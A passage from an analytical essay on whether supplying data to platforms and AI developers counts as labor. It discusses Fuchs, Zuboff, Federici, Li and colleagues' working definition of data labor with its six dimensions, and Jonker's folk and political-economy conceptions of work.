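The fourth premise conflicts with what economists say about the same exchange. Posner and Weyl, who also want platforms to treat users as workers, count free services as the users' wage. Fuchs's point about food doesn't settle the matter, since a farmhand who works for room and board can't spend his wage either, and few people would say he works for nothing. Fuchs's better reply is that Facebook is also the equipment users produce with, and a factory owner who lets workers use the machines hasn't paid them. But a Facebook user, unlike a factory worker, also wants the equipment for her own purposes, such as talking to her friends, so the service is partly equipment and partly payment.

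Users also seem free to leave, which is one reason Brett Caraway objected that capitalists don't directly control what an audience does. Fuchs answers that companies coerce both workers and users, by different means. People without a wage may not survive, and people who leave Facebook may lose touch with their friends, especially if the platform has little competition. The threat to users is real but much milder, and it varies with the service, since switching search engines doesn't cut users off from their friends.

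Fuchs wants to replace platforms with noncommercial services that sell neither access nor data. He wants contributions to have no price, unlike the supporters of Data as Labor, who want platforms to pay a better price for them.

### Whether users create the value

Many scholars who share Fuchs's dislike of the platforms reject his third premise. César Bolaño, whom Fuchs answers in *Digital Labour*, argues that using Facebook is media consumption, which never creates value. In his view, Facebook's employees produced the service, and users merely use it. Fuchs agrees that this is generally true of media, but makes an exception for media that sell their users' activity to advertisers.

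Arvidsson and Colleoni (2012), in *Value in the Information Economy and on the Internet*, object that the value of online activity has little to do with the time people spend on it. A single joke can attract more visitors than a year of careful posts. They also argue that social media companies generally turn this value into money more through financial markets than by selling a commodity. On their account, value comes from the ability to start and sustain networks of emotional ties. Investors pay for a company's reputation, much as buyers pay more for a well-known brand. A company could then be worth billions while earning little from advertisers, which is hard to explain if its value consists of the hours users have put in.

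Fuchs (2012) replied that Arvidsson and Colleoni never define value and that they ignore Marx's distinction between value and price. In Marx's theory, a thing can sell for more or less than its value, so a joke may contain less labor than a year of posts and still fetch a higher price. A high share price may likewise reflect investors' hopes. This defends the theory, but if prices can differ so much from labor time, a platform's revenue is poor evidence that its users' time created the value. Comor (2015), in *Revisiting Marx's value theory*, argues that both sides misinterpret Marx.

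Jakob Rigi and Robert Prey, in *Value, Rent, and the Political Economy of Social Media* (2015), explain platforms' advertising revenue as rent. A landlord who owns a wall beside a busy road can charge a soft drink company to put up a billboard. The drivers make the wall valuable by passing it, but they don't work for the landlord, and the company pays him out of what it earns from its own workers' labor. A platform controls a place where many people gather and charges advertisers to reach them. The rent explanation works well for advertising, since the advertiser wants attention and has no use for the posts. It works less well for data that improves a product. A search company could not rank its results as well without users' clicks, whereas passing traffic does not improve the wall itself.

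Most economists today reject Marx's theory of value and explain prices by supply and demand, so for them the dispute over who creates surplus value has no answer. They can still accept the weaker claim, which Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues based on monopsony, that users get less than they would if they could bargain.

### Unpaid and exploited

People who work for nothing are not necessarily exploited, as David Hesmondhalgh argues in *User-generated content, free labour and the cultural industries*, which discusses Terranova's essay. Most cultural activity in history has been unpaid. Young people who practice the guitar or play football every week help supply the music and sports industries with future professionals, but it would be odd to say that record companies and football clubs exploit all of them. Hesmondhalgh worries that critics who focus on every unpaid contribution will have less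 to say about people whose working conditions are plainly bad.

A critic can reply that a guitarist practicing at home doesn't use a record company's equipment, and the company doesn't own a recording of her practice. Platforms do own, or at least control, the records their users leave. This makes it easier to argue that a platform takes something from its users, but users can still gain a great deal from the exchange. The Wikipedia editor in case 5, for example, wanted to correct the article and succeeded.

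### Wages for housework, wages for Facebook

Feminists had already shown that people can overlook a great deal of work because nobody pays for it. Smythe noted Marx's assumption that workers and their families produce labor power at home, but Marx said little about the cooking, washing and child care this takes. In *Wages Against Housework* (1975), Silvia Federici argued that employers depend on this work, since no one could turn up at a factory every morning without it. In her view, the lack of a wage helps to hide the work by making it look like an expression of a woman's nature or her love for her family, so a woman who resents it seems to be complaining about her own character.

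Federici demanded wages partly so that women could refuse the work. If housework is a job, a woman can bargain over it, do less of it or give it up. In 2014 the artist and curator Laurel Ptak adapted Federici's text for social media in a manifesto called *Wages for Facebook*. Federici had begun by saying that what others call love is unwaged work, and Ptak made the same claim about friendship.

Many housewives enjoyed what they did, did it for people they cared about and never thought of it as work. The parallel with housework is therefore useful against the argument that Facebook users can't be working because the same is true of them. Terranova saw a similar bias in how critics treated unpaid work online. They paid more attention to people who wrote an operating system than to people who chatted for AOL, which she attributed to a masculine idea of labor.

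But housework differs from most data contributions in three ways. If the person who cooks for a family stops, others go hungry that evening, whereas neither Facebook nor its advertisers will notice if one user stops posting. Housework also takes many hours that a woman could have spent on something else, while a search click takes no extra time. And someone washing dishes is trying to get them clean, whereas the searcher in case 3 wants an answer and isn't trying to improve the ranking. The comparison is closer for the AOL volunteers, who kept order in chat rooms for hours at a time, and for the chatbot user who bothers to correct an error. So the history of housework is a good reason not to dismiss a contribution because it is unpaid, but it doesn't show that every unpaid contribution is work.

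### Raw material

Shoshana Zuboff (2019), a critic of the same companies, denies that users are workers. In her account, Google at first used records of searches only to improve its search engine, so users got back all the value of their data as better results. Under pressure from investors after the crash of 2001, Google began to use the records to predict which advertisements people would click. Its yearly revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff calls data beyond what a company needs to improve its service "behavioral surplus".

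In this business, Zuboff writes, users are the source of a free raw material, which companies turn into predictions and sell. She calls users "neither buyers nor sellers nor products". The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that capitalism had turned human life into labor, nature into land and exchange into money so that people could buy and sell them. Zuboff adds private experience to his list, as something distinct from labor. In her view, companies have taken people's right to decide what to disclose.

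The remedy depends partly on whether what users provide is called labor or raw material. An underpaid worker needs a raise or a union. Someone whose experience a company has taken without asking may want the company to stop, and Zuboff says that democracies could outlaw the practice altogether. On this view, paying people for being watched would not address the problem.

Zuboff's description of users nevertheless resembles Marx's description of workers. Users supply something the company can't do without, and the company keeps the surplus and uses it to strengthen its position against them. *Surveillance Capitalism*, a Marx-inspired account that builds on her work, argues that users relate to these companies much as workers relate to industrial capitalists, including in their alienation. Unlike raw material, users can also refuse or bargain. They can leave, use software that blocks tracking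 or organize a boycott. If the important feature of labor is that the people who supply it need protection in bargaining, users qualify as workers in Zuboff's own account, even though she doesn't call them that. She can answer that tenants also need protection from landlords, but renting a flat isn't labor.

Her account is also difficult to apply to data labor. Clicks that improve search, as in Case 3, belong to the early stage, which she regards as fair because the users get the benefit. She objects to predictions sold to advertisers, while the debate about data labor is mainly about data that improves a product, which the person who supplied the data may never use.

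### From platforms to training data

Since 2023, critics have applied these ideas to AI. In *The Unwitting Labourer* (2023), Fabio Morreale and colleagues examine four cases in which people help to train AI systems without knowing it, and argue that the way developers collect this data resembles the exploitation of labor. Fuchs's premises allow for unwitting labor because they concern what users produce and who sells it. Federici's argument is harder to apply to it, because a housewife may not have called her washing and cooking work, but she knew she was doing them.

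Antonio Casilli's *Waiting for Robots*, published in French in 2019 and in English in 2025, treats three groups as parts of one system: people who find jobs through apps, such as drivers; people paid for very small tasks, such as labeling pictures; and people who generate data on social platforms without pay. Casilli argues that the idea that machines are replacing people hides how much human work the machines depend on. The strongest support for grouping paid and unpaid work comes from activities that exist in both forms. A worker paid a few cents to pick out traffic lights and a person who does the same in a reCAPTCHA to buy a concert ticket may produce the same label.

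Casilli's category helps explain where training data comes from, but it groups together people with different stakes. The worker may need the money to pay her rent, while the ticket buyer loses a few seconds, so they don't necessarily have the same complaint.

Training on old content also fits poorly with the idea that users produce value minute by minute. On Fuchs's account, a plumber who answered a question on a forum in 2014 produced value for the forum that year if it sold advertising. An AI developer that trains on her post years later uses a finished answer, much as a manufacturer uses a machine built by someone else. In Marx's theory, machines pass on the value that went into making them but create no new surplus value. A strict Marxist might therefore say that the developer profits from its current employees and data workers and gets the forum answer as a free input. A critic who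 thinks the developer wrongs the plumber needs a different argument, such as one based on ownership, consent or the loss of customers to the chatbot.

### What counts as labor in this tradition

Smythe, Terranova and Fuchs count an activity as labor if a company makes money from it, even if the person doing it has no pay, contract or intention to work. Searching the web, solving a reCAPTCHA and using a chatbot all count as labor by this test.

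The test doesn't cover quite the same activities as data labor. Smythe's television viewer worked even if nobody recorded what she watched, so some of the labor in this tradition creates no data. Li and colleagues give the example of private mailing lists, which can count as digital labor although they don't necessarily help anyone to generate capital. Conversely, they point out that location records and traffic patterns improve navigation software, but people don't commonly regard producing them as digital labor. The driver in case 4 produces this kind of data. Fuchs's argument would cover her if the map company sold advertising, since she generates data as long as the app is on. Terranova writes mostly about people who express themselves, help others or make things, and driving home is none of these.

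Paid contributors also fit the idea of free labor awkwardly. The journalist in case 6 already produces surplus value for her newspaper, and the idea doesn't settle whether the AI developer extracts further surplus value from her or only takes from her publisher. The employee in case 8 receives a wage for the hours when her employer records her, so a Marxist could say that the recording simply increases what the employer gets from the same working day.

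Wikipedia editors are the hardest case for Fuchs. His argument requires a company that sells what users make, and Wikipedia carries no advertising, so an editor produces no surplus value when she corrects an article. An AI company may later train a commercial model on the corrected text. If that makes her an exploited worker, she becomes one because of a decision by a company she has never dealt with, possibly years after her edit. If it doesn't, a company can avoid the charge of exploitation by copying from nonprofit websites instead of running its own platform.

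## The working definition used in computing research

The Wikipedia editor is a hard case for Fuchs because nobody sells her corrections, but she is an easier case for Li and colleagues, who work in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. They define data labor as "Activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation." To qualify, an activity must create or improve data, and that data must help generate capital.

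A man who cooks dinner for a neighbor leaves no digital record, so this isn't data labor. If he photographs the dinner and keeps the picture on his own computer, there is a record, but nobody makes money from it. If he posts the picture publicly on Instagram, he meets both conditions, because Meta sells advertising around such pictures and trains models on them. The Wikipedia editor also meets them if a company makes money with the help of her text.

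Li and colleagues acknowledge that people usually take labor to imply pay, but their definition includes unpaid activity and activity by people who don't know they are producing data. Researchers in their field had already studied housework, leisure and social networking as labor, alongside office jobs and gig work. A narrow definition would also have defeated the paper's purpose of giving contributors more power over large technology companies, because most contributors earn nothing from the data and many don't know that a company keeps it.

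### Digital labor, crowdwork and data work

An activity can be digital labor without being data labor, or the reverse. The private mailing list is digital labor but may fail the second condition for data labor. The phone's location logging is data labor, and only common usage keeps it out of digital labor.

The mailing list could also become data labor without its members doing anything differently. If they use a free email service that trains its spam filter on their messages, both conditions hold. More recent accounts of digital labor overlap even more with data labor. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* describes digital labor as often consisting of producing content, annotating data and evaluating algorithms, and nearly all of that leaves records that companies use.

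Crowdwork means small tasks that many scattered people do for pay. Labeling pictures for ImageNet is both crowdwork and data labor. But universities also recruit people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for behavioral experiments, and Li and colleagues think these may not count as data labor because they don't always lead to capital generation. A paid hour on a university's memory test may therefore not be data labor, even though an hour of scrolling through Facebook is. The difference depends on whether anyone makes money from the results, possibly much later, so work on a university project can also be data labor, as it was for ImageNet.

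The line between data labor and data work is the least clear of the three. Miceli and Posada, in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), define data work as the labor of collecting, curating, classifying, labeling and verifying data. Other researchers apply the term to hospital staff who keep patient records in order. Li and colleagues treat data labor as a part of data work, mainly the part where people generate the data, upstream of cleaning and filtering.

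This doesn't fit their own conditions very well, because an activity can qualify by improving data, and cleaning a dataset improves it. Labeling a photograph also happens downstream of taking it, yet they treat labeling as a standard example of data labor. It also isn't obvious that data labor is a subset of data work, since the searcher in case 3 only clicks and does not collect, curate or verify anything.

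Posada has since used the term more broadly. In a talk for the research institute Data & Society (2025), he said, "We all do data work when we interact with AI." If that is right, the searcher's clicks may well be data work too, but the term would no longer distinguish people who label data for a living.

### Six ways in which data labor varies

Because so many activities count as data labor, Li and colleagues describe six dimensions along which it varies, each of them a spectrum. They collected candidates from the literature on data labor and related kinds of work, merged those that seemed to vary together, and ranked what remained by how clearly they separated real cases. The four researchers relied on their own judgment, without a survey or experiment, and they expect others to add to the list.

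| Dimension | Question | Cases at one end | Cases at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Do people know that someone is capturing what they do? | No: search logs, reCAPTCHA answers | Yes: Yelp ratings, labeling tasks that disclose the collection |
| End-use awareness | Do they understand how the data makes money? | No: articles that later train language models | Yes: clicks that feed targeted advertising |
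| Collaboration requirement | Do they work with other contributors? | No: using a search engine, labeling images on Mechanical Turk | Yes: Reddit discussions, Wikipedia articles |
| Openness | Can the public use the resulting data? | No: browser logs, phone location traces | Yes: Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap, U.S. census records |
| Replaceability | Could many other people supply the same data? | Yes: fixing typos, following labeling instructions | No: writing in a language that training data barely covers |
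| Livelihood overlap | Is the activity part of how they earn a living? | No: search clicks, editing Wikipedia | Yes: art that trains image generators, code that trains programming assistants |

The researchers relate each dimension to two kinds of power. "Power-to" is a person's freedom to make decisions about their own data, such as deleting it. "Power-over" is the ability to make a company do something it otherwise wouldn't. The researchers draw on *Data Leverage*, an earlier paper by some of them, to explain how contributors could gain power-over. Contributors can withhold data in a "data strike", give it to a competitor, or deliberately supply misleading data. These tactics need a group to have much effect.

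Legibility is almost a precondition for the rest, because a person can't withhold data that she doesn't know she is supplying. Unions have found that workers negotiate better when they can show what their labor is worth, and Li and colleagues want tools that help users do the same. One existing tool calculates the value of a Facebook user's attention while she browses. But knowledge is not always enough, because crowdworkers who are suspicious of a task that invades their privacy may still complete it if they need the money.

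Journalists and Wikipedia editors know that a website stores what they write, but may not know that their writing also improves a search engine. Contributors to Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia, told researchers they would feel less motivated if companies used it mainly for profit. End-use awareness therefore gives contributors a reason to act. The researchers admit that it could also do harm if people stopped writing for Wikipedia or for online mental health communities that benefit the public.

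Legibility and end-use awareness are hard to separate. Li and colleagues put the logs behind recommender systems at the illegible end, because people don't know that a company records their behavior. They also rate recommender systems high on end-use awareness, because people can tell from the recommendations that their behavior shapes them. But nobody can understand how a company uses her clicks without knowing that it has them, so the two placements can't both be right for the same user. The researchers do warn that their placements are approximate and differ from person to person. The Data Ethics Club, a discussion group of data scientists and other researchers, also found that the dimensions overlap, as Woodgate reports in *Dimensions of Data Labor* (2023).

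The collaboration requirement comes from research on online jobs, which distinguishes teamwork from individual work. A searcher can switch search engines without letting anyone down, but she has no colleagues to organize with. Reddit's users know one another, and they have coordinated departures over changes to the site's policies. Such ties can also keep people from leaving, as when a Wikipedia editor dislikes companies profiting from her work but stays because she would lose her friends there.

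The idea of openness comes from open-source software, and people who share their data more openly have less control over it. Someone who deletes her Facebook account takes away at least some of the value of her data, especially where the law requires the company to honor the request, but a Wikipedia editor can't recall copies that companies have already downloaded. Because developers can scrape almost anything on the web, Li and colleagues think that publishing online may now be open data labor whether or not the writer agrees.

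Replaceability is close to what economists mean by skill, and it affects power for the same reason as marginal value. A translator of a rare language can charge more than a translator of a common one. People who write in a language that is scarce in training data have a similar advantage, but only if the developer wants to serve speakers of that language. A company that plans to sell its chatbot only in English can do without Icelandic writers. People who supply ordinary clicks have to act in much larger groups to have any influence.

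Livelihood overlap became urgent when image generators and chatbots began to produce what illustrators and programmers sell. An illustrator has more to lose than someone using a search engine, but labor law gives her little help against a developer that never employed her. Li and colleagues would usually give priority to people whose whole careers are at risk, but they warn against ignoring everyone else, since crowdwork emerged when companies found that the hashtags and comments people posted for free were no longer good enough for training.

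They also mention how long data stays useful, but they did not make it a seventh dimension because outsiders know too little about it. A traffic map needs new reports all the time, so drivers could damage it within the hour if they stopped sending them. ImageNet's labels remain useful for years, so the people who made them could not damage it by stopping work now.

### What the definition lets in

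The definition doesn't require effort or intention. In *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI*, their summary for general readers, Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023) wrote that "Data labor is everywhere" and that any digital content people publish contributes. The definition also extends beyond publishing. A man who sleeps with a fitness watch on his wrist produces a digital record of his pulse, and the manufacturer may use it to improve the watch. Perhaps sleeping isn't an "activity", but then only that word excludes him, and Li and colleagues don't explain it. Smythe reached a similar point when he extended the audience's working day to 24 hours.

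The definition also covers paid work. An accounts clerk who enters invoices produces digital records that help her firm make money, so on a literal reading much office work is data labor. Li and colleagues focus on data that benefits prominent technology companies, which would exclude most clerks, but that focus is not one of the definition's two conditions.

"Capital generation" is loose as well. Li and colleagues seem to use "capital" for any contribution to revenue, from selling advertisements to improving a model, which is not how economists use the word. They write that nonprofit organizations and government agencies also rely on data labor to generate capital, though less than technology companies do. They list census records among the products of data labor, yet describe data that serves nonprofits, governments and researchers as not directly linked to large-scale capital generation.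 This leaves it unclear why someone who fills in a census form does data labor when someone who takes a university's memory test may not, since in both cases a public-interest organization collects answers that companies might later find useful.

The Wikipedia editor does data labor only because companies use Wikipedia, unless the organization's own purposes also count. In that case, she would be doing data labor even if no company used Wikipedia, and the word "capital" would add very little to the definition.

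### Labor that depends on what happens later

Suppose a woman posted a bicycle repair guide on her own website in 2009. The site had no advertising and few readers. In 2023 an AI developer trained a model on a copy of the page. The guide was a digital record from the start, but it didn't help anyone generate capital until 2023, so it isn't clear whether or when she did data labor.

The answer depends on what "useful" means. If a record is useful only once somebody has used it, then her evening of writing in 2009 became data labor in 2023, because a stranger used what she wrote. Someone who wrote an equally good guide on a site that no crawler ever visited did no data labor. If a record is useful whenever somebody could use it, both writers were doing data labor in 2009. But almost any record might be useful to some company someday, so this reading excludes hardly anything.

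Li and colleagues don't choose between the two. They write that generative AI has moved a lot of earlier writing and music toward the unaware end of end-use awareness, which implies that this work was data labor before anyone trained a model on it. But most of it already made money for some platform, so this doesn't settle how to classify the bicycle guide.

The same ambiguity affects the employees whose keystrokes Meta recorded. If Meta never trains a model on the recordings, they were useful in the sense that Meta could have trained on them, but they have not helped to generate any capital. The one-line definition seems to include these employees, but the condition that explains it seems to leave them out.

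A description of a person can reasonably depend on later events. A woman becomes a grandmother when her daughter has a baby, though she does nothing new. But labor normally gives people claims at the time they do it, to a wage or to safe conditions, and nobody could have owed the bicycle writer those in 2009. Li and colleagues suggest that people in her position might seek "back pay" from the companies that profit. Back pay is normally money that an employer should have paid earlier. The developer owed her nothing until it copied the page, so she might instead claim something more like a license fee. Whether the developer needed her consent for the new use is a separate question.

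### The reply that the definition is a tool

Li and colleagues call their definition a working definition, although their conclusion describes it as a formal one. If it is only a working definition, its breadth matters little, because it is meant to gather the cases and the dimensions and then show which cases need what kind of help. The searcher in case 3 and an illustrator whose drawings trained an image generator both do data labor. The searcher may not know that the company logs her clicks, and she is easy to replace, so she mostly needs information and a very large group to join. The illustrator knows that her drawings are online and depends on them for income, so she needs a way to refuse, and perhaps payment.

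This is a good defense of the dimensions, and the comparison helps decide what to do. It is a weaker defense of the word "labor", since the advice for the searcher would be the same if she were called a user. In their summary for general readers, Li and colleagues recommend more transparency about how companies reuse data, ways for contributors to give feedback, and a fair share of the revenue. Privacy laws already require some transparency without treating anyone as a worker, and the feedback channels are modeled on shareholder meetings, which are for owners. Only the share of revenue sounds like something owed to workers, and owners could claim that too.

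The word also has drawbacks. In Woodgate's account, members of the Data Ethics Club denied that scrolling through Twitter, reviewing a business on Yelp or solving a reCAPTCHA is labor. They thought the term was disrespectful to people who label data for a living and need a union, and to artists whose work companies have taken. They preferred to call most contributors "data producers" and to treat scattered data as a natural resource, with the work starting when somebody mines it.

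The complaint about disrespect has some force, but the alternative of treating data as a natural resource doesn't fit the Yelp reviewer well, since she may spend half an hour writing a careful account of a restaurant. The club's own view of artists also suggests that effort and skill matter to its members, and a natural resource has neither. The club did accept that thinking of these activities as labor changes how people approach them, which is much of what the researchers wanted.

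### Use and criticism since 2024

Researchers who have adopted the definition have not always kept to it. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, quote it word for word. They use it to connect two complaints: that AI companies take the work of writers, artists, programmers and Wikipedia editors without paying, and that they pay too little for labeling. They consider it especially harmful when a company uses a system built this way to replace the people whose work went into it. Shortly afterward they write that the benefits of AI go to privileged groups while data labor falls to marginalized people, for example in the global south. That is plausible for badly paid labeling but not true of data labor as they have just defined it, because the definition also includes the scrolling of a rich New Yorker.

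Li and Vincent have themselves moved toward a narrower group. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) still trace much of the value of AI products to data labor. But they build their proposal around "information producers", such as journalists, researchers and creative professionals, and list data labor alongside creative work and knowledge work. They argue that because anyone can copy information almost for free, competition pushes its price toward zero and people stop investing in making it. This argument applies best to people who set out to make something, since people using a search engine will keep clicking on results to find answers, whatever the price of clicks.

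In the same paper, Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to confirm that groups of information producers may bargain together without breaking antitrust law. The law already generally exempts American employees who form a union, but independent sellers who agree on a price can be breaking it. Whether contributors are workers or sellers therefore matters legally, and calling their activity data labor isn't enough to exempt them. Vincent and colleagues ask for a new safe harbor, a rule that would protect such groups whatever one calls them. They don't argue that contributors are employees.

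Stevie Chancellor, who helped write the definition, has since co-written *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, a study of people who influence AI systems without having a direct contract with them. The study doesn't depend on the concept of labor. It describes participation as a ladder with three rungs. People first need to be well informed, then to be able to agree or refuse freely, and finally to have some say in what comes of their contribution. The bottom rung resembles legibility and end-use awareness, but the ladder applies whether or not a contribution counts as work. It fits the bicycle writer better, since her complaint may be that nobody asked her.

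Another criticism is that human-computer interaction research uses "labor" too casually. In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, Qin and Cheon (2026) found the word applied to managing a personal budget, seeking support on Reddit and maintaining open-source software as a volunteer, where it often meant little more than effort. Following Marx, they call human effort "work" when it is viewed as making something useful, and call the same effort "labor" when it is viewed as a source of value that owners of capital take. For example, a flight attendant's smile is emotional labor because it brings in money for the airline.

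The definition of data labor meets this standard fairly well, since it mentions capital, and Qin and Cheon count reviews and search histories as free labor when companies profit from them. The two approaches differ on volunteers who maintain software. These volunteers meet the conditions for data labor once a company trains a programming assistant on their code, but Qin and Cheon treat their case as an example of loose usage. Also, the airline hired the flight attendant to smile, whereas the volunteers may never have dealt with the company that trains on their code.

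Vincent returned to the word "labor" in 2026, in a paper with the business ethicist Tae Wan Kim called "Are We Horses?". Kim and Vincent ask whether people who use digital platforms are more like horses that leave manure behind or like workers who help create value. Miller, in *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*, reports for Carnegie Mellon University that clicks and scrolls constitute a "thin form of labor". In the abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Are We Horses?*, Kim and Vincent write more cautiously that such activities "can function as" thin labor, and they offer no final theory.

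Calling the labor "thin" concedes something to critics who think that scrolling isn't really work, but it doesn't set a minimum for what counts as labor. The man asleep with his fitness watch might be doing extremely thin labor or none. According to The Living Library, Kim and Vincent's main concern is whether platforms use data on fair terms. They draw partly on the law of unconscionable contracts, which are agreements so one-sided that a court may refuse to enforce them. A borrower can sign such a contract without having worked for the lender, so a case for fairer terms on these grounds could succeed even if scrolling isn't labor.

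## Whether contributing data is work in the ordinary sense

In *Is Data Labor?*, Jonker (2025) suggests why it is hard to set a minimum for what counts as labor. People have two ways of deciding what labor is, and scrolling looks like labor by only one of them. In everyday life, people call something work if it takes effort and has a certain importance, which Jonker calls the folk conception. Labor law has more to do with workers' position in the economy, especially why they so often end up with bad terms. Jonker calls this the political economy of labor.

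Jonker's question is mainly about behavioral data. He argues that this data comes out of an ongoing interaction between a user and a platform, and that the question is about the user's part in that interaction. This is his reply to the objection that data can't be labor because data is a thing and labor is an activity. The platform decides what the user can click on, but a factory's layout also shapes what its workers do, and they are still working.

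### Two people playing the same game

In Jonker's example, Joti is an investment analyst who plays the video game *Call of Duty* to unwind. When her spouse calls her to dinner, she answers that she is busy. Her spouse can fairly reply that she isn't, because she is only playing a video game. Johan plays the same game professionally and is practicing the same maneuver as Joti. If he says he is busy, his spouse can complain that he works at dinnertime, but it would be odd to tell him that he isn't busy.

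Jonker concludes that work has a special priority, so other people normally have a reason not to interrupt someone who is working. This priority depends on how people regard the activity, and they can give it even if the activity is unpleasant or does nobody much good. Johan, for example, may hate drilling the maneuver. Since he and Joti do the same thing, a recording of their screens wouldn't show which of them was working.

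People also think that work deserves recognition, usually including pay, because it takes effort. Jonker suggests that a worker makes an effort when she fits her body, will or schedule to the job, although she could have done something else and to some extent would have preferred to. A celebrity who gives up an evening of television for a paid appearance meets this standard, even if the appearance is easy. Marx wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect plans the building in his mind first, but Jonker doubts that planning is essential. An artist's model earns money partly from how she looks, and pregnancy and child care also involve much that nobody plans.

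Most data contributions hardly count as work by this test. Jonker describes a professor who types keywords into a search engine while researching a paper. She is working for her university, but most people would say she isn't also working for the search company, which trains its system on her query and clicks. She couldn't excuse herself from dinner by saying she had to generate training data. The query takes no more thought than her own research requires, and it adds very little to the value of the search engine.

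The dinner test also distinguishes two people who produce the same label. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk can say she will be late because she has pictures to label. The ticket buyer in case 2 would rather skip the reCAPTCHA, so she makes a small effort of the kind Jonker describes, but nobody would call her busy with it.

Jonker accepts that some contributions are work in the everyday sense, such as filling out paid surveys or rating a chatbot's answers for pay. But companies already treat these as labor. He thinks supporters of Data as Labor have to show that the other contributions are generally labor too, and that a few counterexamples aren't enough. This is a fair demand to make of anyone who claims that people work all day when they are online, but it is less fair to someone with a narrower proposal. For example, one could propose paying the chatbot user in case 7, who goes out of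 her way to correct a mistake, without proposing to pay the searcher in case 3.

### How far to trust everyday judgments

Everyday judgments about work have been wrong before, as the history of housework shows. Jonker himself calls the folk conception conservative, because it grew out of European philosophy and the industrial era. It has also changed a great deal. Plato and Aristotle thought the highest goal in life was free time to seek the truth and saw busyness as a distraction from it, whereas many people now see leisure as the distraction.

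Housework passes the everyday test for work if one applies it without prejudice, since someone cooking dinner is plainly busy, but a search click still doesn't pass. Housework is therefore a better reason to apply the test carefully than to abandon it.

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt separated labor, which meets the body's recurring needs, from work, which makes lasting things that people share. Farming and housekeeping are labor in this sense, while making a table or a poem is work. Jonker notes that most data contributions would be labor, since they involve little thought and leave nothing lasting, but that this should not please supporters of Data as Labor, because Arendt thought labor was crowding out work in modern life and regarded this as a misfortune. The Wikipedia editor in case 5 would probably be doing work, since her article lasts and readers share it. Jonker sets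 the distinction aside, partly because Arendt overlooked how much caring for children and other dependents helps create a shared world.

He uses the folk conception to explain why so many people find it silly to call scrolling labor, without trying to settle whether that conception is correct. He thinks platforms might still have to treat users as companies treat workers, but for other reasons.

### Three features of labor markets

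Many labor laws exist because workers are usually in a weak position to bargain. Jonker traces this weakness to three features of labor markets and finds a counterpart to each in the relationship between users and platforms.

| | Labor | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly everyone sells their labor | Nearly all internet users hand over data |
| Who can walk away more easily | The employer | The platform |
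| What the stronger side may do | Exercise open-ended authority over employees | Reuse the data in ways that nobody has specified |

Most people sell their labor because they have regular bills and want a steady income. Few own enough to live on rent or interest, and starting a business is risky. Employers can end the relationship more easily than workers can because large companies produce more cheaply, which limits the number of employers in most industries. A worker who leaves usually can't make the same product as cheaply on her own. A car company that loses one welder can go on making cars, but the welder loses her income. Employers' authority is also open-ended because no contract can list everything a company will need next year. Jonker doesn't think these features are universal, and a sought-after software engineer may be able to get the pay she asks for.

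Nearly all internet users rely on ad-funded services, such as search, email and social networking, that collect data about them. One user's departure hardly affects the platform, because the marginal value of her data is close to zero. Platforms also keep data in case it becomes useful later, and their terms usually allow them to reuse it. Jonker gives the example of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which data collected from Facebook for academic purposes helped the Trump campaign profile voters. Training a chatbot on old forum posts is similar, though a developer that copies the posts from a public page may have no agreement with the people who wrote them.

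Someone who accepts all this could still prefer to compare users to investors, as Kim and others did in 2021. Shareholders also hand something over without knowing exactly what managers will do with it. The law deals with this mainly by making companies disclose information and restricting what managers can do for their own benefit. Jonker replies that shareholders lack this knowledge because other people run the company for them, as is normal in modern companies. A platform, by contrast, could tell users about each new use of their data and ask for permission. He thinks platforms don't do so because users have too little power to insist.

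He points to the cookie notices that European privacy rules led to. The notices were supposed to give people more control over who tracks them, but people find them annoying and keep accepting the tracking. This is evidence that information isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that people lack bargaining power, since many may accept because each notice matters too little to spend a minute on.

### Where the comparison is weak

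A user who leaves a platform loses a service, which is less serious than losing a wage and perhaps a home, but the loss can still be considerable. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a reporter who cut five technology giants out of her life. She spent six miserable weeks struggling with basic digital tasks, and the companies didn't notice. Her experience supports Jonker's claim that a platform can do without a user far more easily than the user can do without the platform. He adds that some services, such as email, become harder to leave the longer people have used them.

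The difference still affects which protections make sense. A minimum wage helps people who need money and would otherwise have to accept whatever pay they could get. Users don't rely on platforms for income, so the comparison with work supports limits on how platforms use their data better than it supports a minimum payment. The employee in case 8, however, depends on her employer for income and may be unable to refuse the recording without risking her job.

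Low marginal value also works differently for users and workers. A worker can usually be replaced, but the employer still needs someone to do the work. If a nurse leaves a hospital, the hospital has to find another nurse to cover her shifts, so her work is worth a lot to the hospital even if she has to accept less than it is worth. If a searcher switches to a different search engine, the company doesn't have to replace her clicks. Her data may be worth almost nothing on its own, which makes her a weak bargainer but is also a reason to think that the company owes her very little. The fact that nobody pays her therefore doesn't show that she is underpaid.

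One reply is that marginal value can be a poor measure of what people contribute together. Suppose ten people push a stalled bus that eight could have moved. If any one of them had stayed away, the bus would still have moved, so each person's marginal contribution is zero, but it would be strange to conclude that none of them helped. The searcher could likewise claim a share of what everyone's clicks are worth together, although with a billion searchers her share might still be small. The other reply is that she may care more about how the company uses her data than about money. A leak of her searches could do her great harm, even if they were worth little to the company.

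Polanyi's view of labor, which Jonker uses to explain why the law protects workers, fits data only in part. Polanyi wrote that labor is "only another name for a human activity which goes with life itself". People don't produce it for sale, and an employer can't buy it without also gaining power over the person who supplies it. A miner who sells eight hours of labor has to spend them underground, breathing whatever is in the air. That is why there are laws on safety and working hours.

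The claim that labor isn't made for sale is, if anything, truer of behavioral data. A welder welds car bodies only because someone pays him, but the driver in case 4 would drive home anyway. Unlike labor, though, data can be used without the person who produced it. Once the map company has a record of the driver's trip, it can keep using that record even after she has died, whereas a company that wants more welding needs the welder to come back.

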